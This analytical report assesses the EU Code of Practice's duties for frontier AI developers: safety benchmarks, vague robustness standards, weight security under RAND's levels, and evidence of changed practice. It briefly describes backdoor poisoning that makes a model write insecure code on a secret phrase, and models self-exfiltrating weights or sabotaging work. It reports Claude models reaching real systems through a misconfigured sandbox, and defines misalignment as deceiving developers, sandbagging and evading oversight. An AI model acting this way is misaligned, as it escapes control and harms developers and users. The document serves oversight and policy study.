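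The choice of benchmarks explains much of the gap. The researchers' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, but the six benchmarks leave out those tests and the confidential ones that outside evaluators run. One general-knowledge exam, MMLU, supplies 59 percent of the questions. Most of those appear to be practice material that comes with the dataset, since the exam itself has only about 16,000 questions. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much effort developers put into each risk.

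The zeros are more informative because, although Gemini may have mislabelled a few questions, it is unlikely to have overlooked a substantial set about evading oversight. The study supports the conclusion that a developer cannot meet the Code with the usual public exams alone, but it does not show that developers fail to test for these capabilities in other ways.

There are also specialised safety benchmarks, including the 19 in the open pipeline that Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026. Besides the large falls under worst-case scoring, they found that published questions can misrepresent how models compare. On the original questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 out of 100 for safety and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. When the same requests appeared in simulated work scenarios, Qwen's score fell to 64 and GPT's rose to 88. Emmerson and colleagues exclude the original questions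 from their final scores because models may have seen them in training.

The pipeline also shows how much a single safety score depends on its designers' choices. Readers can decide how heavily a model's general capability should count against it:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the measured safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight given to capability. One model might score 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another 70 for safety and 20 for capability. At w = 0, the first ranks higher, by 80 to 70. At w = 0.5, the second ranks higher, by about 75 to 57. Both rankings are defensible, since a more capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail.

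The pipeline provides limited evidence of robustness against deliberate attack because its rewordings and scenarios do not change in response to the model's answers. Even the worst-case scores therefore leave out attackers who adapt. The rewriting is also less reliable for manipulation, where a human checker judged that only 67 percent of a small sample still tested the original harm, compared with 96 percent for loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues say that their scores do not measure legal compliance.

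### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

The AI Office may find it hard to prove that a developer fell short if nobody can say how robust safeguards must be. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare between companies. A developer could answer any criticism by pointing to its own experts, methods and threshold, and no harmonised standard exists to settle the dispute.

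Samwald and colleagues add to the problem by requiring evaluations to go beyond best practice. This assumes that best practice is known, but in October 2026 AISI was still setting out which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) explain the Code's "state of the art" as including current best practices, although the Code's glossary requires something better. They also misread other parts of the Code, so this is only weak evidence that the term confuses careful readers.

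The usual reply is that a precise test would be worse, because developers would prepare for that test and attackers would move on. Good evidence supports both claims. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because developers quickly block the exact wording of widely shared ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A law that required developers to block a fixed list of attacks would reward those defences.

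A fixed test can still expose an unsafe model, even if it cannot prove that a model is safe. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard on this principle, which requires models to resist known types of jailbreak that other developers' safeguards already stop. Passing does not show that a model is secure, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. A developer that relies on safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable can hardly claim to be at the state of the art if attacks that competitors' models withstand succeed against its own.

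The Code's wording is therefore probably enforceable against a developer whose safeguards clearly fail, but much less so against one whose safeguards are mediocre. FAR.AI's standard would not help with every risk, because it covers weapons and cyberattacks but not manipulation or loss of control. Its first version also leaves out adaptive attacks.

To narrow the gap, GovAI recommends that developers measure their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily testers bypassed them, with separate reports for each way of offering the model. Developers would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. This would make Norland's results comparable with a competitor's, but someone would still have to decide what results are good enough.

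Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make judgement calls, including when to stop testing. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why, but could still make different choices from one another. In one of her examples, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of its dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but a competitor that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for an equally dangerous model.

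Choosing when to stop testing can distort results in a similar way. Suppose that 0.6 percent of attacks would get past a filter. A round of 500 random attempts has a 5 percent chance of finding no successful attacks. If the developer patches only the attacks found in each round, the underlying rate hardly changes, and over ten rounds there is a 40 percent chance that at least one round will find none. A developer that stopped there and reported only the last round would seem to have strong evidence that the filter is robust. AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, but estimates can be precise even if the testers did not try the right attacks.

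Disclosure would let the AI Office see that there had been ten rounds and ask why the developer stopped after the tenth. It would not show how many rounds are enough, and developers could learn to give standard reasons that reveal little. The proposal also depends on a revision of the Code. Until then, the Office can request a signatory's records of key decisions, but it has to know which decisions to ask about.

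## What protection against theft and sabotage must a model have?

Norland's case for releasing its model depends on filters that run on its own servers. A thief who copied the weights would be able to run the model without those filters. After fine-tuning away any refusals, the thief would have the model that scored 63 percent on the biological test. Norland could not suspend the thief's account, see the prompts or get the copy back.

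A stolen model is also cheap to use, because the thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only for the computers that run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and gives the cost of running a large model as less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Better safeguards against misuse can make theft more tempting, according to an argument from Anthropic relayed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document. As developers check customers more strictly and block more misuse, dangerous help becomes harder to get through the ordinary service, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

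### The attackers a developer must name

Commitment 6 of the Code requires a signatory to protect its models and physical infrastructure well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised release and unauthorised access are acceptable. The duty lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a retired model on an old server still needs protection.

The signatory starts by defining a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires the goal to include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities. Norland might list criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

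The Code does not specify how skilled these attackers are. A goal of stopping amateur hackers and careless employees would mention both compulsory groups, though the AI Office could object that such a goal does not make the risk acceptable. The Code is also unclear about when a signatory must include foreign intelligence services. The natural reading of "expected" is that a signatory must include a state in its goal if it thinks that state will probably try to steal its model, even if it doubts that it can stop the attack.

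To meet the goal, the signatory applies the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, but it may replace any of them with another that achieves the same stated objective. For example, the appendix requires signatories to keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects the keys from copying. Norland could use its cloud provider's key vault instead if it justified this in the Model Report. Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable.

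### What the measures in Appendix 4 stop

The most basic measures keep intruders off the company's network. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password is not enough to log in. Under a "zero trust" design, the network keeps checking users and devices even after they connect, so an intruder who takes over one laptop cannot move around freely. Email filters catch messages that trick staff into revealing passwords, and regular updates fix known software flaws. The signatory also needs a policy on portable devices. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

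Other measures protect the model's weights. The signatory must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, because one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can let a thief bypass the other protections. It must set up alerts for when the weights are copied to devices it does not manage. It must also encrypt the weights in storage and transit, so that someone who steals a storage drive cannot read them.

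Ordinary encryption does not protect a model while it is running, because the processor needs the decrypted weights. *Confidential computing* reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrators cannot read. The hardware also proves which software is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. The Code requires it only "as appropriate".

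#### Interfaces and output rates

Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A researcher can send prompts or start a training run through a hardened interface, which returns the results but not the weights. Under Appendix 4.3, the signatory must authorise each person and program with access to the weights, check these authorisations at least every six months, and review the software for flaws. It must also limit how many people can reach the weights without using a hardened interface. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

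The appendix also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose Norland's weights take up one terabyte. Stealing them would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic uses such limits and expects them eventually to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who has already gained extensive access to its systems.

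Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A busy chatbot has to send out a lot of text, so a limit high enough for all its customers might also let a thief steal the model slowly.

#### Insiders, sabotage and models that copy themselves

Signatories must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights. These checks can keep out someone who applies for a job to steal the weights, but they cannot predict whether a trusted engineer will later accept a bribe. The appendix therefore also requires training on recognising and reporting insider threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity.

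Sabotage can start with the training data. An attacker who adds doctored documents might teach a model to write insecure code when it sees a secret phrase and to behave normally until then. The signatory must therefore check the data for signs of tampering. This check would not detect changes to the finished weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company worries that sophisticated attackers could modify its models after training to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' ends. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that verifies whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

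The Code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights to an outside computer or sabotage the company's work. The protection it lists against copying is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model's code can reach. Isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment.

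#### Testing the company's defences

Appendix 4.5 requires "frequent red-teaming" of the company, not of the model. A security red team might send Norland's engineers to a fake login page, try to enter the data centre dressed as technicians, or look for unregistered copies of the weights. Good results in one kind of test are weak evidence about the other, since even excellent filters are useless if an intruder can copy the model from an unprotected server.

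Developers use "red-teaming" for both attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and attempts to break into a company's systems. Anthropic's goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", which it completed in October 2026, covered jailbreaks of its biological-weapons filters, not break-ins to its network. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can also cover either, but the ones in Appendix 4.5 are for flaws in the developer's public-facing software.

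The signatory must also install tools that detect suspicious activity, have a security team to respond to alerts, and give outsiders a secure way to report problems. But it needs an independent security review only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and it decides for itself whether that is the case. A company that overestimates its security staff may therefore skip a review it needs. This rule is weaker than the one for dangerous capabilities, where outside testing is the default.

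### RAND's five security levels

The signatory must explain in the Model Report how its measures meet the Security Goal and how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The Code's example of such guidance is RAND's report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and estimates which attackers could use each. It defines five security levels, each with a benchmark list of measures that builds on the level below.

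| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
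| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives an operation. A leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to withstand, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to withstand. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

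The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists cover only theft and copying, so they offer little guidance on sabotage.

The measures in Appendix 4 span several of RAND's security levels. Multi-factor authentication appears in SL1, bug bounties in SL2, hardened interfaces in SL3, and confidential computing and staff integrity tests in SL4. But the appendix leaves out several parts of SL3, including approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security, and checks on the whole supply chain. A signatory could apply every measure in the appendix and still fall short of SL3. If its Security Goal includes protection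 against criminal syndicates, it probably needs to do more, because it must meet that goal as well as apply the listed measures.

### How the target changed between drafts

The third draft of the Code, published by the European Commission in March 2025, required "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". Signatories would have had to withstand well-resourced and motivated non-state attackers, including human and AI insiders. The draft also referred to the higher goals of SL4 and SL5. The final Code drops the minimum level but still requires the Security Goal to cover outside non-state attackers and insiders.

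There was a reasonable case for dropping the SL3 target. RAND did not write its lists as legal requirements, and they will become outdated as attacks and defences change. The final version also specifies which measures companies should take, whereas an SL3 target leaves them to argue about what counts as equivalent. But the final version could have kept SL3 as a description of the attackers without making RAND's list of measures compulsory. Without SL3, the AI Office has no agreed way to tell a demanding Security Goal from a weak one.

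The March draft also protected "associated assets" such as training data, training code and algorithmic insights, meaning techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. The final Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that stole two years' worth of insights could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing power.

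Insights are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. The main defence is to limit how much each employee knows, which also makes it harder for researchers to work together. Stolen insights are also less immediately dangerous, because a thief can use stolen weights at once but must build a new and expensive model before a stolen technique can do harm. The final Code's narrower scope is therefore easier to justify than its lack of a minimum level.

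### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). When it introduced the protections in May 2025, Anthropic described the security part as protecting model weights "against non-state threat actors". According to the commentary on its August 2026 report, the standard covers attacks by cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or by states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently withstand those last two groups.

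In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic later explained its decision to sign the Code, it attributed the change to a deeper understanding of the threats and of what its models could do.

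On RAND's scale, this is roughly SL3 against outsiders but possibly less against insiders, depending on who counts as sophisticated. Anthropic might therefore have had trouble meeting the March draft's minimum. The final Code requires the Security Goal to include insiders but does not specify how capable they are, so narrower coverage of insiders may be enough.

States are a harder problem for Anthropic. It has acknowledged that it may at some point be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". If it expects such an attack, its Security Goal should include states, and it can't currently claim to stop them. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable anyway, perhaps because a state with its own weapons programme would gain little from the model. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and a state might also pass the weights on to others.

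Anthropic is working on stronger protection. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October that the company had built prototypes of isolated environments to see how much they would slow its work, but had put little effort into the matching physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to improve security broadly by July 2027.

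The other developers' published plans are harder to compare. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared them with the Code's security measures. Google's framework referred to SL2, SL3 and SL4 but did not list the measures for each level, because the company expected them to change. OpenAI's gave only examples of security controls. The institute found safeguards against misuse but no security target for Meta and xAI, and no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

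Outside assessments offer little evidence about whether these defences work. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave one company a B-, the highest grade for safety frameworks, and two others an F. But these grades are for the companies' policies and were not based on attempts to break in. The AI Office may see more evidence, since the Model Report must include available outside security reviews as far as confidentiality allows.

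An incident in April 2026 shows why protecting the weights is not enough. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models, according to the commentary. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get the weights. Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, but most of the specific measures in Appendix 4 would not have prevented this breach, because the flaw was in a supplier's environment.

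### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August report considers GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as capable as Claude Mythos 5, but gives no test results to support this.

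Even if the blogger is right, Mythos 5 would not be exempt, because it would be equal to the other company's model, not inferior to it. Claude Fable 5 would not be exempt either, since it has the same weights and more safeguards. But Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model from February 2026, would be exempt. Anthropic could stop applying Appendix 4 to it and still comply with the Code, because another company had published a better model.

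The Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. If GLM 5.3 were better at hacking than Opus 4.6 but worse at biology, a thief who wanted help with biology would still have a reason to steal Opus 4.6. One of the recitals requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. On that basis, a model should qualify only if it is inferior in every capability that matters to systemic risk. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the comparison in advance.

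The case for the exemption is that securing a weaker model achieves little when criminals can download a stronger one for free. Strict security is expensive and slows researchers down, so a developer should focus on models that would give a thief something new. RAND similarly writes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The Code extends this to other, weaker models, which is reasonable as long as the public model is better for the purposes that matter.

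The case against the exemption is much stronger for sabotage than for theft. If an attacker altered Opus 4.6 so that it inserted flaws into customers' software, the existence of GLM 5.3 would not help those customers. Yet the exemption also removes the Code's duties to check training data and isolate models. Another problem is that any developer in the world can lower its competitors' security duties by publishing a powerful model, and nobody can reverse this, because people will keep their copies.

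Article 55 has no such exemption. A provider must still give its model "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and the Commission could decide that this includes protection against sabotage even when theft would add little risk. A narrower exemption would waive only the measures against theft. It would also require the comparison to be made separately for each systemic risk, as the Code already does for models that are similarly safe or safer.

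## Have the duties changed developers' work on robustness?

The best evidence of how developers test their safeguards is in the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office and mostly stay confidential. Outsiders have to rely on safety frameworks, company statements and system cards (documents about a new model's tests and risks). These sources show that developers have rewritten their policies since July 2025, and the Code probably caused some of the changes. They contain much less evidence of new attacks on safeguards.

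### How a legal duty could change the work

The most direct effect of the duties would be that companies run tests they would otherwise have skipped. If this has happened, tests such as fine-tuning attacks should appear more often in system cards after July 2025, especially those from companies that signed the Code.

A duty to keep records could make testing more careful even if the tests stayed the same, because an engineer who expects a regulator to read the results may repeat a sloppy test before writing it up. Longer reports would be weak evidence of this, since a company can describe old work in more detail, and testimony from staff would be stronger.

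Under the Code, a release can also depend on whether a safeguard holds. Evidence of this effect would be a real developer postponing a release because a safeguard failed, as in the Norland example. None of the frameworks compared below records such a decision.

The requirement for state-of-the-art tests could also create demand for better methods. Some researchers, including Emmerson et al. and Prandi et al., have clearly designed their studies around the Code, but this doesn't mean that developers use the results.

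A deal that OpenAI signed in October 2026 with NASK, a Polish research institute, is more loosely linked to the law. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two will work together on testing advanced systems, finding weaknesses and strengthening safeguards. The deal came less than three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply, but the timing alone does not show that the law prompted it.

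### What developers already did

OpenAI was running adversarial tests on its own models before EU lawmakers agreed to require it. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. The board put "a strong emphasis on adversarial testing" and had already reviewed GPT-4.

Written frameworks also predate the Code. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more later made the same promise. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Meta, had published a framework.

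Some of these frameworks already made a release depend on safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute notes that the policy's ASL-3 standard also required red-teaming the safeguards and repairing them quickly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) adopted a framework that covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

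The Code closely resembles these policies. When Anthropic explained its decision to sign, it wrote that the required Frameworks "build upon" its own. So if a developer's current framework resembles the Code, that is poor evidence that the Code changed anything.

### What five developers added

| Developer | Last framework before the Code | Later frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, in use by July 2026 |
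| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025; version 3.1, April 2026 |
| xAI | Draft framework, February 2025 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Version 1.1, July 2025 |

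OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has the clearest link to the Code. It names the Code and is the public summary of the company's Framework under it. It is also the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires. Several of its procedures match the Code's. OpenAI applies safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and considers every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. The framework also cites the Code's appendix on models that are similarly safe or safer.

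However, the new document is vaguer than the old one about attacks against safeguards. OpenAI says it assesses how effective its safeguards are, and that outsiders "may" stress-test them when a model approaches or reaches a new risk tier. The document does not mention jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks.

OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report under the older Preparedness Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The report covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they worked and how much risk remains. This is closer to what the Code requires for safeguards, and OpenAI adopted it three months before the Code came out.

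Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law and "other regulatory requirements", which presumably include the EU's. It said much of the content reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The announcement listed the risks covered as weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. A description updated in July 2026 also lists harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added this risk in the meantime, or may have left it out of the announcement because that was about California's law. The July page also describes internal and external red-teaming for jailbreaks, but links it to voluntary commitments made through the G7 and at Seoul.

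Parts of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) use the EU's language, though it does not mention the Code. Google defines its frontier models by their "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities", both terms from the Act. One of its security measures, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", repeats a phrase from the Code.

Google's most concrete change concerns theft. Earlier versions recommended RAND's SL2 for models that reach the company's thresholds for dangerous misuse. The April 2026 version recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Every signatory of the Code must include insiders and non-state outsiders in its Security Goal. Google's examples of added measures, such as checking training data for tampering and isolating untrusted inputs, also have close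 equivalents in the Code's Appendix 4.

There is no similar change for jailbreaks. Google gives jailbreak robustness as an example of evidence that attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards, but neither its change log nor *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, lists this example as new.

xAI published its framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after it signed the Safety and Security chapter. It had published a draft in February, so it was working on a framework before it signed. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI planned safety training and filters against misuse but did not link them to its own risk thresholds. The Code requires that link.

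Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code, although Article 55 still binds it. Version 1.1 of its framework is dated four days after the Code, probably too soon to be a considered response to it. Meta gave filtering and staged release as examples of safeguards but did not commit to a fixed set, according to the same assessment. It had also not updated the documentation for Llama 4 Maverick to reflect its framework.

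In autumn 2025, both Meta and xAI promised less than Anthropic or OpenAI, although xAI had signed and Meta had not. This is weak evidence against a strong early effect of signing. Even a larger sample would not settle the question, because companies that already did the work had less to lose by signing.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which explains how its practices fit the Code. OpenAI says it will show how it has "strengthened" its approach "in line with the EU framework", but most of the testing practices it describes are older. It writes that it has "for years" tested models extensively before release, published system cards and brought in outside experts through its Red Teaming Network. It dates its Preparedness Framework to 2023.

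The newer items are OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and its work on cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme helps legitimate defenders use its models while trying to reduce misuse. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also worked with EU and national cyber agencies to provide its most advanced cyber models. The Code lists staged access as a safeguard, but OpenAI does not attribute the programme to the Code. It also does not name any jailbreak or fine-tuning test that it added because of the law, or any release that the law delayed.

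It is hard to tell from this account whether the duties caused any change. A company about to face a regulator has good reason to present itself as compliant, and describing the rules as a continuation of its own habits also supports OpenAI's call for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" regulation. The 2023 statement confirms that OpenAI's adversarial testing predates the duties, but OpenAI may have added tests that it reports only to the AI Office.

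### What outside assessments found

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation techniques that eight developers reported for one recent model each with the requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

Only three of the eight companies reported methods for bringing out their models' full abilities in tests. Anthropic used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not refuse requests in its tests for weapons risks, and improved its prompts by studying failures. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge. It also used a version that did not refuse requests, but did not say in which tests. Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests and 50 retries in tests for deceptive alignment. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention any such methods.

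The institute could check only what companies had disclosed, so a developer with that entry may still have run such tests. Four of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok-4 and DeepSeek's R1, also came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Google's relatively detailed testing therefore cannot show the effect of a duty already in force, and xAI's silence about Grok-4 was not a breach.

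The comparison also has no earlier models as a baseline, so it cannot show whether developers improved. It concerns how well developers measure dangerous abilities, while the Code deals with attacks on safeguards in a separate appendix.

Later evidence of adherence is piecemeal. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. The complaint concerns California's law rather than the EU's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

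A Commission spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Both cases raise doubts about OpenAI's disclosure, but they are weak evidence of how hard it tries to break its own safeguards. The short testing periods given to outside evaluators are more relevant to that question.

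Providers also partly set the criteria for assessing their adherence, as Martino Lena points out, so a company can follow its own Framework exactly and still test less than a competitor.

### The Code or something else?

The think tank interface (2025) argued that the Code matters because it is connected to binding law, unlike the Seoul commitments and a similar G7 process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* predicts that companies will follow the Code because similar incentives "overwhelmingly compelled" them to adopt earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation. This prediction is too confident, because signing the Code does not create the presumption of conformity that the article describes as the incentive, and Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023. The article also acknowledges that the Code's Framework resembles existing safety policies.

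The Code's influence is hard to separate from that of California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, compares the two. Both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the Code covers harmful manipulation. The guide lists standards for model evaluations, such as access and time for outside testers, only under the Code. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow those frameworks.

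Developers probably publish full compliance frameworks more because of California's law than because of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Anthropic published its framework shortly before the Californian law took effect and more than four months after the EU duties began to apply.

The Code is more likely to have led companies to cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework restored it under the Code's term, "harmful manipulation". In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), and Anthropic's July 2026 description also includes it. California's law can't explain this pattern, but the companies may have had their own research reasons.

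Even here, the effect on testing seems small. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that many of these risks are better monitored after release than evaluated beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires signatories to assess all four specified risks before release. Google also calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory.

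Other passages have mixed origins. OpenAI's definition of loss of control starts with wording from the Code, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It ends with wording from California's law, autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. METR (2025) has marked up a model framework to show which passages come from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither.

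Developers' own fear of misuse explains their work on robustness better than either law does. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, two months before the Code was published. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, xAI's model was far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. All three companies had signed the Safety and Security chapter, so their shared duty cannot explain the difference. The duty may still have made all three models more robust, but there is no measure of how robust they would have been without it.

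The US government gave developers another reason to test. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to these reviews in June 2026 under President Trump's voluntary executive order. The company could use the same test results for American reviewers and for its Model Report. A new test introduced around that time would therefore not be clear evidence of EU influence, even though EU enforcement was about to begin.

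The evidence so far mostly supports the view that the Code recorded existing practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by an American think tank, found a similar pattern in US states, where the most ambitious bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But a law that records existing practice can still matter if companies later want to abandon that practice. Anthropic argued that California's law stops developers from quietly dropping their commitments as models become more capable or competition grows.

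Companies can change their voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this rewrite the most significant yet. The old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause development, which the rewrite loosened. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs.

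Under the Code, Anthropic must still determine that every systemic risk is acceptable before a release, whatever its voluntary policy says. If this requirement keeps a company from cutting back its tests, a comparison of its practices before and after July 2025 will show no change, even though the law has had an effect. The protection is limited because each company decides how much risk it will accept. The published frameworks contain no example of a developer that wanted to weaken a safeguard but kept it because of the Code.

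### Misuse and misaligned models

A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In a jailbreak test, a tester plays a malicious user and checks whether the model helps. To detect misalignment, testers have to find out whether the model would deceive its developers, hide its abilities or evade oversight even when nobody asks it to. The Code covers jailbreaks, and it covers misalignment through its rules on loss of control and sandbagging.

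Developers' published plans are further along on misuse than on loss of control. OpenAI has set tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, but calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI listed training, system prompts and filters as safeguards against misuse, but only training and a system prompt against loss of control. The general benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined and FAR.AI's minimum standard also cover loss of control less well than misuse.

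Google and Anthropic have both considered misalignment, though. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for deceptive alignment before the EU duties applied. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and its compliance framework covers sabotage.

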